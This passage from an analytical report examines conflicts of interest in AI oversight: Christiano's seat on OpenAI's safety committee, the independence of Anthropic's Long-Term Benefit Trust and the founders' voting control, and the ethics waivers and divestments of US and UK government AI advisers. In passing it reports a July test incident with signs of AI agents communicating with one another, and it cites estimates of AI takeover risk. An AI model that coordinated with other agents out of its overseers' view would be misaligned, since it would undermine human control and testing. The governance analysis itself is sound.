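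The recusal at CAISI does not cover any of this. The Foundation could add a narrow recusal for Christiano's work at OpenAI, letting him read METR's reports and question its researchers but keeping him out of decisions about whether to keep, drop or pay it. The committee would keep his expertise where it is most useful. OpenAI's rules for these assessments already deal with conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so they are an obvious place to address the link.

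### The case for appointing him

Few people have thought for as long as Christiano about how an advanced AI system might escape human control. Before he joined, Kolter was the committee's only specialist in AI safety. The members are part-time and the committee has no known staff, so it depends heavily on what they can work out themselves. The main questions in the July incident were technical, such as whether signs of agents communicating with one another were serious enough to stop a test. A general or a lawyer would need help to answer them.

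The Foundation argued instead that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Christiano's public record supports this. In his statement he wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at about 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, stressing that these were rough personal estimates. He also wrote that joining the board did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices, and he asked people to judge the company by behavior and results that outsiders can verify.

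His criticism did not soften after he became a director. On a podcast in November 2026, speaking as a private citizen, he put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year at closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). He said that developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft, and that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. It seems unlikely that a director trying to please OpenAI's managers would have said this, or that one protecting an old friend would have mentioned Anthropic.

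Financial News reports criticism that AI companies recruit officials to influence regulation, and *OpenAI Report Card* describes the appointment as a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack. Both may be partly true without making the appointment a bad one. Christiano had to give up the part of his government work that most affected OpenAI, which should limit any influence the company gains there through him. He also received a vote on halting OpenAI's models, which he thinks may be extremely dangerous.

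Christiano's views on the danger of AI may make him more likely to support a delay, but they are not a conflict of interest, and the Foundation knew about them when it chose him. Public criticism is only indirect evidence of how he acts on the committee. Better evidence would be how often the committee has delayed a model since he joined, and whether he has ever stepped aside from its discussions. OpenAI does not routinely publish either, and the two delays that Kolter described became public only because Musk sued the company.

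## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

OpenAI's safety committee consists of its own directors, some of whom run businesses that depend on its models. Anthropic gave part of this oversight to outsiders through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees and included Paul Christiano until 2024. The trustees appoint most of Anthropic's board and may not own shares in the company. This ban deals well with conflicts of interest that come from owning shares, but it doesn't cover friendships, shared employers or the prospect of a job at the company. In August 2026, a sitting trustee became an Anthropic executive.

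### How the trustees exercise power

The law lets the directors of a public benefit corporation weigh the public interest against profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company thought this was not enough because directors are directly accountable only to shareholders for how they strike the balance. In 2023 the company therefore created the Trust and gave it a special class of stock, Class T. This stock has no economic value and carries no vote on ordinary shareholder business, but it lets the trustees elect and remove four of the seven directors.

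Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that Anthropic's prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. A pseudonymous analyst, loops (2026), found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the company must notify the Trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Trustees who thought a model too dangerous to release could advise the managers, try to persuade the directors or, as a last resort, replace the directors. Replacing directors takes time, however, and a company may decide on a release within days.

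Trustees serve one-year terms. The existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company's 2025 announcement of an appointment, so the company has a say in who oversees it. Short terms make it easy for the other trustees to drop one who has grown too close to the managers, but just as easy to drop one who has become a nuisance.

The Trust's majority on the board also depends on its seats being filled. Jay Kreps, one of its four appointees, resigned in May 2026, and according to loops the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October. The Trust had appointed three of the remaining six directors: the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the former White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The other three were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi. If those six had split evenly, Dario Amodei,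 as chief executive, would have had the tie-breaking vote unless he had a conflict of interest. Anthropic describes the Trust's appointees in its prospectus as a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, which remains true when a seat is empty.

### What the ban on shares leaves out

On the cover of the prospectus, Anthropic describes the Trust as "an independent body of financially disinterested trustees". This is a stricter standard on share ownership than that of the stock exchanges, which allow independent directors to own stock in the company. Many of those directors receive part of their pay in stock. An Anthropic trustee does not profit if a hurried release raises the company's value.

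The trustees do have a financial interest in keeping their seats, since they receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, according to The Information. This pay resembles the directors' fees that the exchanges exclude from their $120,000 limit. It does not rise with Anthropic's profits, and it is reasonable to pay people for the work. But it gives a trustee with an ordinary salary a good reason to stay on friendly terms with the colleagues who decide whether to reappoint them.

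Social and professional independence is harder to establish. When Anthropic (2026) announced Ben Bernanke's appointment, it described the trustees as independent of its management and investors, and the first reason it gave was that they hold no equity. A founder's closest friend could also meet that criterion. The exchanges' rules on independent directors do not apply to trustees, so no board has to make a formal finding about their other ties.

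### The first trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, after a search of about a year. Dario and Daniela Amodei sat on that board. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky's foundation, was also a director until 2024.

Several of the first trustees had links to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to determine how to do the most good. Many of its members regard advanced AI as a serious danger. Zach Robinson ran the American arm of Effective Ventures, which housed several of the movement's organizations, and had been chief of staff at Open Philanthropy. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the Trust, had been a managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky also co-founded. Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a health charity that GiveWell had recommended to donors.

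Dustin Moskovitz, the movement's largest funder and the source of most of Open Philanthropy's grant money, also invested in Anthropic in 2021. The Trust's rule against owning shares applied to the trustees but not to the donors behind their organizations.

Nobody has shown that any of these ties affected the choice of a director. A shared belief that AI could be catastrophic may even have made the first trustees more willing to restrain the company than a typical board would be. But because the trustees were chosen from a small circle, one who helped force out a founder would have had to explain it to friends, funders and former colleagues the two had in common.

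Jason Matheny, who ran the research organization RAND, left the trust in December 2023 to prevent conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US government. Bahl and Robinson had also finished their terms by the time Anthropic announced a new trustee in January 2026, leaving Shah as the only one of the original five trustees still serving.

### A Trust with fewer ties

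| Trustee | Position when appointed | Time on the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023, now chair |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND | 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Head of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action | 2023 to January 2026 at the latest |
| Zach Robinson | Head of Effective Ventures US | 2023 to January 2026 at the latest |
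| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | Since June 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Fellow at the Brookings Institution, former chair of the Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 |
| Chris Stubbs | Professor of physics and astronomy at Harvard University | Since October 2026 |

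Most of the newer trustees are known for their work in government, universities and foreign policy. They have fewer obvious links to the founders' circle, but they have professional ties of their own. Fontaine heads a think tank that publishes research on AI and national security, so Matheny's reason for leaving seems to apply to him too. A paper on chip exports, for example, could affect Anthropic's business, and readers might not know that Fontaine is a paid trustee. Both men may have had good reasons for their different decisions, but Anthropic has not explained what outside work it considers compatible with the role.

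According to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026), Stubbs was senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's largest faculty and helped secure its access to leading models, including Anthropic's Claude. Harvard announced that he was giving up the role less than three weeks before Anthropic announced his appointment. He remains on the faculty's committee on generative AI, which may help decide which AI tools the faculty uses. The conflict there is mainly Harvard's, because he has a paid position at one of the suppliers. Recusing himself from decisions about suppliers would resolve it. Harvard's spokesperson did not immediately respond to the newspaper's request for comment, and Stubbs referred questions to Anthropic.

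This change in membership has left the Trust with less expertise in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The present trustees are a global health executive, a foreign policy specialist, an economist and an astrophysicist, and none has made a career in AI safety research, as Christiano had. They are probably freer than their predecessors to displease the founders, but they depend more on the company's staff to explain what a dangerous model can do.

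### From trustee to executive

Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, spent about seven months on the Trust. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026) reports that Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer on 4 August 2026. He had an earlier link to the family of Anthropic's president because he ran the Carnegie Endowment when Karnofsky became a visiting scholar there in 2024. There is no evidence that this influenced his selection as a trustee.

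For most of his time on the Trust, Cuéllar was one of only three trustees. In that period the Trust appointed Narasimhan to Anthropic's board and Bernanke as a trustee. Bernanke was appointed less than four weeks before Anthropic announced Cuéllar's new job. If Cuéllar was already discussing the job by then, he had a conflict of interest, because he was helping to choose the overseers of his future employer. The dates of any talks and any recusal are not public. Publishing them would show whether there was a conflict, as it would for Christiano's move to OpenAI.

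It is also unclear what rule governs a move like this. Neither The Harvard Crimson nor Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, mentions a waiting period. Cuéllar went straight from one post to the other, so any waiting period in the Trust's rules either did not cover his case or was waived.

The move weakens the ban on trustees owning shares. Companies like Anthropic usually give senior staff equity, so a trustee who becomes an executive can acquire the interest that the Trust's rule prohibited. Even a trustee who only hopes for a job has a reason to please the managers before owning any shares. Barring trustees from working for the company for a year or two after they leave the Trust would remove most of this incentive. It might also deter some good candidates, though probably not many, because most trustees already have demanding jobs elsewhere.

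Anthropic can fairly say that it hired Cuéllar openly and that he left the Trust to take the job. His knowledge of law and foreign policy also makes it easy to see why the company wanted him. But his new position creates another tie. He is a member of the Harvard Corporation, the university's highest governing body, so an Anthropic executive now helps govern the institution where Stubbs, one of the four trustees, is a professor. A tenured professor has little to fear from that, and the two may have no dealings, but any list of the trustees' interests should include it.

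### A brother, a sister and a husband

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president and board chair, Daniela Amodei, are brother and sister, and her husband, Karnofsky, works on its safety policy. The cover of the prospectus gives the siblings' names and positions but not their relationship. However, SEC rules require a company to disclose elsewhere in the document any family relationship between its directors and executive officers, up to first cousins and including relationships by marriage. This rule does not cover Karnofsky, who is neither a director nor an executive officer, so his job falls under the separate rule on related-party transactions.

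A board's most basic duty is to decide whether to keep the chief executive, but the person who runs Anthropic's board meetings is the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and works for him. A court would not treat her as disinterested in a vote on his dismissal. If both siblings recused themselves, the Trust's appointees would have a clear majority of the remaining directors, even with one of their seats empty. The family tie therefore matters more for ordinary decisions, such as whether to postpone a product, because nobody would expect either sibling to recuse themselves and an even split would leave the decision to Dario Amodei.

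Because the Trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, so it need not have an independent nominating and governance committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, found that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The exemption exists because a controlling owner can look after its own interests. At Anthropic, the controlling owner is the Trust, which is supposed to check the managers, but its control allows a manager to sit on the committee.

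The practical effect may be small, since the trustees pick four directors and the founders' votes will decide the other three. But governance committees often advise the board on which directors are independent and how to handle their conflicts of interest, and the chief executive's sister is a poor choice for that work. Nasdaq still requires the audit committee, or another independent body of the board, to review related-party transactions. Directors from outside the family should therefore review the terms of Karnofsky's employment.

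A trustee's friendship with any of the three would fall outside all of these rules, but trustees' pay may be covered. The SEC's rule on related-party transactions covers anyone who owns more than 5 percent of any class of voting stock, and the Trust owns all of Class T. On a plain reading, large payments to the Trust would be reportable, but it is less clear whether payments to individual trustees would be.

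### The founders' 50.1 percent

Anthropic's founders own little of the company. Dario Amodei has only about 2 percent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. After an ordinary listing, outside shareholders could therefore have outvoted them. Just before the listing takes effect, Anthropic will issue a single Class F share to a company that its seven founders jointly own. That share will give the founders 50.1 percent of general votes, and selling more stock to the public will not reduce that percentage.

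The siblings hold two of the seven founders' places and would need two more founders for a majority, so they cannot direct the share by themselves. If a majority of the remaining founders cannot agree, the share's votes generally follow those of the public shareholders, according to Popular AI. Dario Amodei also has some votes of his own. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two irrevocable proxies among the documents filed with the prospectus, which let Amodei vote the shares of two charities. The founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, but these proxies show that they could give away shares and still keep the votes.

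Anthropic justifies this arrangement by saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Without it, outside investors could press the company to release models sooner or spend less on safety, which is a real danger for a company that may have to give up revenue to avoid harm. But the arrangement protects the founders' judgment equally well if they are the ones who want to release models sooner, and each of them has a stake worth billions of dollars.

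The founders' power will end once most of them have left. The Class F share will then disappear, and the board will divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, which makes a takeover harder. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on. If so, the trustees' independence will matter most in that period, and nobody has yet chosen those trustees.

### Who can overrule the trustees

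For three years Anthropic kept the agreement that governs the Trust private. Outsiders relied on *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a summary by the lawyers John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. It described three ways to amend the arrangement. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this last route a "failsafe" against the trustees and wrote that the required supermajority would grow over time as the technology became more powerful.

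*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical essay, focuses on the supermajority failsafe. Anthropic had not published the size of the supermajority, so outsiders could not tell whether a few large investors could reach it. The essay also notes that only the company and groups of stockholders with large, long-held stakes can enforce the Trust's terms. The trustees therefore answer mainly to parties they may need to resist, whereas OpenAI had to give two state attorneys general written commitments about its safety committee.

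Criticism of the secrecy continued until Anthropic filed its prospectus. On 7 October 2026 loops called on Anthropic to publish the agreement. On 22 October the *Wall Street Journal*, in an article that Bilanz republished as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), called the Trust opaque and its rules undisclosed. Four days later Anthropic filed a trust agreement and a founders' agreement among its 33 exhibits, as Rijo reported. No law required Anthropic, as a private company, to publish the rules, though three years would have been a long wait for those of a public regulator.

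The new share classes address part of the critics' concern. Class N shares, which belong mostly to Anthropic's strategic business partners, carry no vote except where the law requires one, so the companies that supply and finance Anthropic would find it hard to unite against the trustees. The remaining risk comes from inside the company, where, on Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees support them. Employees will hold their own class of voting stock, which they lose if they join a competitor.

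It is hard to predict how employees would use such a vote. Many joined Anthropic because of its concern for safety, and they may see a danger before any trustee does. But they also own shares and work under the founders. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, nearly all the staff sided with him, and the board agreed to his return. A dispute between Anthropic's founders and its trustees might well end the same way, regardless of the rights attached to each share class.

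### Too weak or too strong

Investors' advocates have the opposite worry, that the people guarding a company's mission may have too much power. Fortune (2026) compared the AI companies' arrangements with that of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board clashed with its owner, Unilever. One critic told the magazine that this was "an ill-considered arrangement", because the board could harm Unilever and board members "couldn't easily be removed". Buyers of Anthropic's stock will similarly have little control over the trustees or the founders.

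Anthropic's defense is that it has given outsiders more formal power than its competitors have. No outside body can replace most of the board at Google, Meta or SpaceX on the public's behalf, and at OpenAI the Foundation's directors would mostly be replacing themselves. Morley, Berger and Simmerman described the Trust as "a kind of modest experiment", and the failsafe makes sense for an experiment, since the company could not know in advance whether five strangers would use their power well. The appointments also count in the Trust's favor, because Hastings and Narasimhan have run large companies and do not need Anthropic's approval.

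The weakness of this defense is that very little is known about the Trust's record. There is no public report that it has ever removed a director or opposed the managers on a release. The managers may have behaved well, the trustees may have persuaded them privately, or the trustees may never have tested their power. According to The Information, the trustees often attend board meetings, which gives them both knowledge and regular contact with the people they oversee.

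The trustees have one regular chance to address the public, in the public benefit report that Anthropic intends to publish every year. The *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with two pages of commentary from the Trust. The trustees could use those pages to disclose their outside jobs, their personal ties to Anthropic's leaders, and any decision from which one of them stepped aside.

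## Government AI advisers in the United States and Britain

In 2025 the White House let its main adviser on AI policy, David Sacks, keep stakes in hundreds of technology companies and keep working at his venture capital firm. This was more permissive than Anthropic's policy, which bars its trustees from owning its shares. Sacks had written permission, without which some of his work could have been a crime under federal law. Britain had faced a similar problem two years earlier with the investor Ian Hogarth, and dealt with it mainly by having him sell investments.

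### What US law asks of officials

The main US law on officials' conflicts of interest, the criminal statute 18 USC 208, bars executive branch employees from taking a personal and substantial part in a particular matter if they know they have a financial interest in it. Giving advice counts as taking part. The interests of a spouse, a minor child or a general partner in business count as the official's own. So do those of any organization where the official is a director or employee, or is negotiating for a job. A willful violation can lead to five years in prison.

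A contract with one chip maker is a particular matter, and so is a rule on chip exports, because it affects an identifiable industry. A tax cut for every business in the country would be too broad. The effect on the official's finances also has to be direct and predictable, and regulations exempt some small holdings, such as up to $15,000 of shares in a listed company.

An official with a larger interest can take part after getting a waiver. The official must first disclose the interest in full to whoever appointed them. That person may then decide in writing that the interest is too small to be likely to compromise the official's work. The agency must give a copy of the waiver to anyone who asks, although it can withhold some details. For members of federal advisory committees, another test is whether the government's need for their services outweighs the potential conflict.

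A separate ethics regulation, 5 CFR 2635.502, concerns the appearance of partiality. An official should normally stay out of a matter if a close relative, household member or employer from the past year is a party to it and a reasonable person who knew the facts would doubt the official's impartiality. The regulation also covers organizations that employ the official's spouse, parent or dependent child. The agency can authorize the official to take part anyway. A breach is a disciplinary matter rather than a crime.

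The regulation's main limit is that it applies only to matters with specific parties, such as a contract or an investigation. An official whose sister runs an AI company would have to stay out of a decision to buy that company's model, but could usually help write testing rules for the whole industry. Friends outside the official's household are not on the regulation's list of relationships, although an official who worries about some other tie is supposed to ask for advice. Another regulation forbids officials to use their office for the private gain of friends, but enforcing it requires showing that the official misused the office, which is much harder than showing a risk of misuse.

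Sacks was a special government employee, meaning someone who works for the government, with or without pay, for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. The status lets agencies consult experts who would not leave their careers, since they can keep outside jobs and income that regular officials would usually have to give up. When Trump chose Sacks, Fortune (2024) reported that the status would not require him to sell or publicly disclose his assets, but that conflict-of-interest rules would still apply.

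### The waivers for David Sacks

Sacks worked at PayPal with Elon Musk and Peter Thiel and started the venture capital firm Craft Ventures in 2017. He was unpaid as the White House's "AI and crypto czar," a job he accepted on condition that he could keep working at Craft, according to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025).

Weiss (2025) reported in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* that Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings, of which at least $85 million was his own. He also gave up stakes in Amazon, Meta and Musk's xAI, and began selling interests in about 90 venture capital funds, Loizos (2025) reported in *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*. Meta and xAI both develop frontier models, so giving up those stakes dealt with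 his most direct interests in the companies his advice would affect.

Sacks had two waivers for his remaining investments. The first, dated 5 March 2025, covered cryptocurrency. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes its scope as "particular matters of general applicability", which means rules for the whole industry rather than decisions about one company. The White House acknowledged that Sacks could affect the value of his own investments, but it considered his remaining private cryptocurrency holdings, which were under 3.8 percent of his investment assets, too small to influence him.

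The second waiver covered AI. The *Times* reports that Sacks received both waivers in March, but the White House did not post the AI waiver online until 13 June, according to Axios (2025). In May, weeks before the waiver was posted, he negotiated a deal to send 500,000 American AI chips, mostly Nvidia's, to the United Arab Emirates. His spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, said that none of his holdings benefited from the deal.

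The White House wrote that Sacks had started or completed the sale of "over 99 percent" of his holdings in companies that could raise a conflict. The *Times* reviewed his filings and counted 708 technology investments that he had kept, directly or through Craft, at least 449 of which had ties to AI. Both figures may be right, because the *Times* counted companies while the White House was presumably measuring value, and a few large holdings can be worth more than hundreds of stakes in start-ups.

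The White House labeled 11 of the 449 companies as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware, though 41 of the companies have "AI" in their names. The *Times* found that the waiver listed Palantir, which sells AI-powered automation, as "software as a service". The White House conceded that many of the software companies were likely to use AI in their core business "at some point in the future". Since the same was true of almost any software company by the end of 2025, the labels did not reliably show which companies Sacks's advice could help.

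Kathleen Clark, a government ethics scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, objected to judging the holdings by their share of Sacks's wealth. She told Loizos that a stake of 3.8 percent may be trivial for a law professor but is "a heck of a lot of money" for Sacks. For someone with $1 billion invested, it would be $38 million. The FDA committee member who received a waiver on similar grounds had a far smaller holding.

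Clark also noted that federal regulations require an agency to consider potential profit. This seems the stronger objection, because venture investors expect most of their stakes to fail and a few to multiply many times in value. The value of a start-up stake on the day an official signs a waiver is therefore a poor measure of how much the official could gain.

### What outsiders could check

The White House knew of Sacks's interests and had to give its reasons for the waivers in writing, whereas the boards that should have ruled on James Craigie's friendship and Shivon Zilis's tie to Musk did not know about them. The *Times* could count Sacks's investments, and criticize how the White House had labeled them, largely because of what the waivers contained.

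The public filings omit the value of Sacks's remaining stakes and the dates on which he sold the others, so outsiders cannot work out whether he profited from a policy before selling. The full financial disclosure form he gave the government is confidential. In a May 2025 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the public therefore could not verify the facts on which the cryptocurrency waiver rested (Senate Banking Committee, 2025).

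Warren also asked whether the Office of Government Ethics (OGE), the federal agency that oversees these rules, had supported that waiver. The White House stated in the waiver that it had consulted OGE but made the decision itself. Trump had dismissed OGE's Senate-confirmed director a month before the waiver. Under section 208, waivers are decided by the appointing official, who usually wants the person in the job. Clark described the waivers as "like a presidential pardon in advance", according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). That comparison overstates the protection if Sacks acted outside the waivers' terms, since a waiver covers only the work it describes.

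Some of David Sacks's interests were easier to see in company announcements than in government documents. He stayed on the board of Glue, an AI-assisted chat start-up that announced $20 million of new funding in October 2025, partly from Craft. Vultron, which sells AI software to government contractors, advertised that its funding came from the firm "co-founded by White House A.I. adviser David Sacks". Both investments predated his government job, according to Hoffman and Vultron's chief executive. Even so, a company that names a serving official to impress customers gets some benefit from his office.

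The waivers also did not cover Sacks's friendships. He hosts the podcast *All-In* with three other investors, and his co-hosts interviewed several cabinet secretaries while he was in government. Sacks helped draft the AI Action Plan, the administration's main AI policy, and planned for the podcast to host the July 2025 event at which Trump announced it. The *Times* saw a proposal asking sponsors for $1 million each for access to a private reception and other events. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, insisted on a co-host. Hoffman said that the reception never took place and that the podcast lost money on the event.

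### Sacks's defense

Sacks called the article a "nothing burger", and his lawyers accused the *Times* of misunderstanding his status as a special government employee, according to TheWrap. The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict* reports that their letter also warned that publication would show "reckless disregard for the truth". The *Times* stood by its reporting. Nonzero's *The David Sacks Problem(s)* notes that the newspaper did not accuse him of doing anything illegal.

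Sacks's main argument was that the job had cost him money, since he sold promising investments to take it. That is probably true, given how AI companies' valuations have risen, and it is good evidence that he did not take the job to get rich. But the conflict comes from the investments he kept. He could lose money by selling his xAI stake and still gain from a policy that helps several hundred other companies. He also argued that the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) had approved his waivers and found no conflict in Craft's investments. Hoffman said more specifically that OGE had decided he should sell some types of AI company and not others. If so, an ethics office had at least examined the categories, although outsiders can't read its advice.

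It is much harder to show that Sacks's holdings changed his advice. He worked to remove limits on chip exports and pressed for an executive order against state AI laws, both of which suited the industry. He defended the exports by arguing that the US would beat China if the world used American technology. He has long opposed AI regulation, and an adviser with the same opinions and no investments might have given the same advice. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser and one of Sacks's fiercest critics, told NPR that Sacks's judgment worried him more than the conflicts did.

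The spread of his investments does not show he was neutral, because rules for the whole industry could help most of his companies at once. A voting record like those of the FDA's committees would help settle the question, but White House advisers do not have one.

### After the czar post

Sacks left the position in March 2026 after reaching his 130-day limit, according to GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. Senator Warren's office (2025) had asked him the previous September whether he had already exceeded it. The days were not consecutive, so an outsider would need a dated list to check the count. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, now leads the White House's AI task force and, as a Senate-confirmed official, has to file a public financial disclosure.

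Sacks became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (Mitchell, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, 2026). The council writes reports and recommendations for the president. Twelve of its 13 members, including Mark Zuckerberg, are industry executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group. Members of such councils usually serve as special government employees, and section 208 still applies to those who do. It is unclear whether Sacks has a new waiver for this role.

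Sacks has remained influential since leaving his old job. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) reported that Trump abruptly postponed an executive order on AI in May 2026 after Sacks relayed industry concerns. A month later, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described him as stepping back from day-to-day involvement. Section 208 restricts what people do as officials, so it may have applied if Sacks raised those concerns as co-chair of the council, but it did not apply if he called the president as a private citizen and friend.

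The *Times* count still seems to be the fullest public account of Sacks's AI investments. Craft's holdings include the weapons maker Anduril and the AI coding company Replit, according to the Revolving Door Project. Sacks also helped fund SpaceX, which has since absorbed xAI, but the *Times* does not report whether he kept that investment. If he did, the merger would have again given him a stake in xAI, a frontier developer whose shares he had sold.

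Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, found from a Utah company filing that two Craft executives, Mark Woolway and Brian Murray, are directors of Innovation Council Action, a group that campaigns against AI regulation. Craft replied that it does not donate to the group and that employees may join nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. Sacks endorsed the group when it launched, and it has repeated his warnings that AI companies' calls for a coordinated slowdown amount to "regulatory capture".

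### What Ian Hogarth sold

Britain relies less on criminal law and more on codes of conduct. The code for board members of public bodies requires appointees to declare private interests, including those of close family, that might conflict or seem to conflict with their duties. The department's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, agrees with them how to handle each interest.

In June 2023 the British government named Hogarth to chair its Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute and then the AI Security Institute. He was a general partner at the venture capital firm Plural and had personally invested in several AI companies, including four within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera. The taskforce's successor tests frontier models, including Anthropic's, so if Hogarth had kept his stake in Anthropic, his staff would have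 been examining the products of a company he had invested in.

*Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), a register from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, records that he sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in the AI company Faculty, although it was outside the taskforce's scope. He arranged to receive no personal gain from Stability AI.

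Unusually, the department had the sale price based on the shares' value in June 2023, when Hogarth became chair, rather than their value when he sold them. If a stake was worth £100,000 when he started and £300,000 when he found a buyer a year later, he would get £100,000, so nothing he did in office could increase his proceeds. Private shares can take a long time to sell, and this rule removes the conflict during the wait. Anthropic's value has risen enormously since 2023, so giving up those shares probably cost him a lot.

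Hogarth also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share confidential information with outside interests. He kept his job at Plural but recused himself from its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. This part of the arrangement is weaker, because he would still know what he had learned at the institute when choosing Plural's other investments. There is no public evidence that he misused that knowledge.

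The register says that Hogarth's spouse heads a carbon removal start-up and that the department considered her other investments to be outside the institute's scope. It does not name those investments, or Hogarth's own remaining investments that the department judged unrelated. It also omits the size of the stakes he sold, the sale dates and the buyers. The public can find out what Hogarth gave up and how the department set the price, but not much about what he kept. For Sacks, the public has a long list of what he kept but no prices or dates for what he sold.

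### Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic

Matt Clifford drew up the British government's AI action plan and advised the prime minister on AI until 2025. He was also the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has funded ambitious research with public money since 2022 but does not regulate AI companies. At the start of September 2026 he joined Anthropic as managing director for international affairs, leading its work with governments outside North America, according to The Stack.

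Clifford at first meant to stay at ARIA. In *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*, Figueiredo (2026) reports the company's defense that he would recuse himself from anything involving Anthropic, that ARIA and its ministry had agreed to this, and that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided on purchases and on spending by individual programs. This was a reasonable argument for a research funder, since few of its decisions would involve Anthropic. At CAISI, by contrast, Paul Christiano had to give up all model evaluations because recusing himself from OpenAI's affairs was not enough.

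But a chair also helps set an agency's direction, and a recusal from matters involving one company would not cover a choice between funding AI research and funding something else. Clifford's new job was to deal with governments, including the one that had appointed him. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about the arrangement, and on 7 September Clifford announced his resignation, saying he did not want his job to become "a distraction" from ARIA's work, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

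The Secretary of State asked Clifford to stay on until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, and he agreed, with safeguards against conflicts. The overlap that his resignation was meant to end therefore continued for two months. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that Onwurah welcomed the resignation but asked to see the conflict assessments behind the original arrangement. The assessments would show when ARIA and the ministry learned of the job and what they considered. The public does not know when Clifford's talks with Anthropic began or whether he stepped aside from matters affecting the company during them.

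There is no public evidence that Clifford favored Anthropic while he was an adviser, and he left that role well before joining the company. Others have made similar moves. Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister when Hogarth became chair, now advises Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan, joined OpenAI in July 2026, according to Financial News. A recusal agreed after such a move can't remove the suspicion that the person was already thinking about the next job while in government.

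### Suzanne Ashman's declaration

Sovereign AI is a British government body with a £500 million fund that invests in AI companies but does not oversee them. In May 2026 it announced that its new leader would be Suzanne Ashman, a venture capitalist and former general partner at LocalGlobe and Latitude. Sovereign AI (2026) described the job as identifying promising founders. The risk is that public money goes to the wrong company, not that a dangerous model passes a test. But the fund publishes a statement about its managing partner's conflicts, which is a useful example of what such statements can leave out.

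The table sets out the contents of Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026), dated August.

| Subject | What the declaration gives | What appears to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Three months, five stages and more than 60 candidates, with no part for ministers | Names of the outside experts who interviewed her |
| Money | A general mention of "financial interests" | Any company, fund or amount |
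| Relatives and friends | A general mention of "personal" interests | Whose interests they are, and in what |
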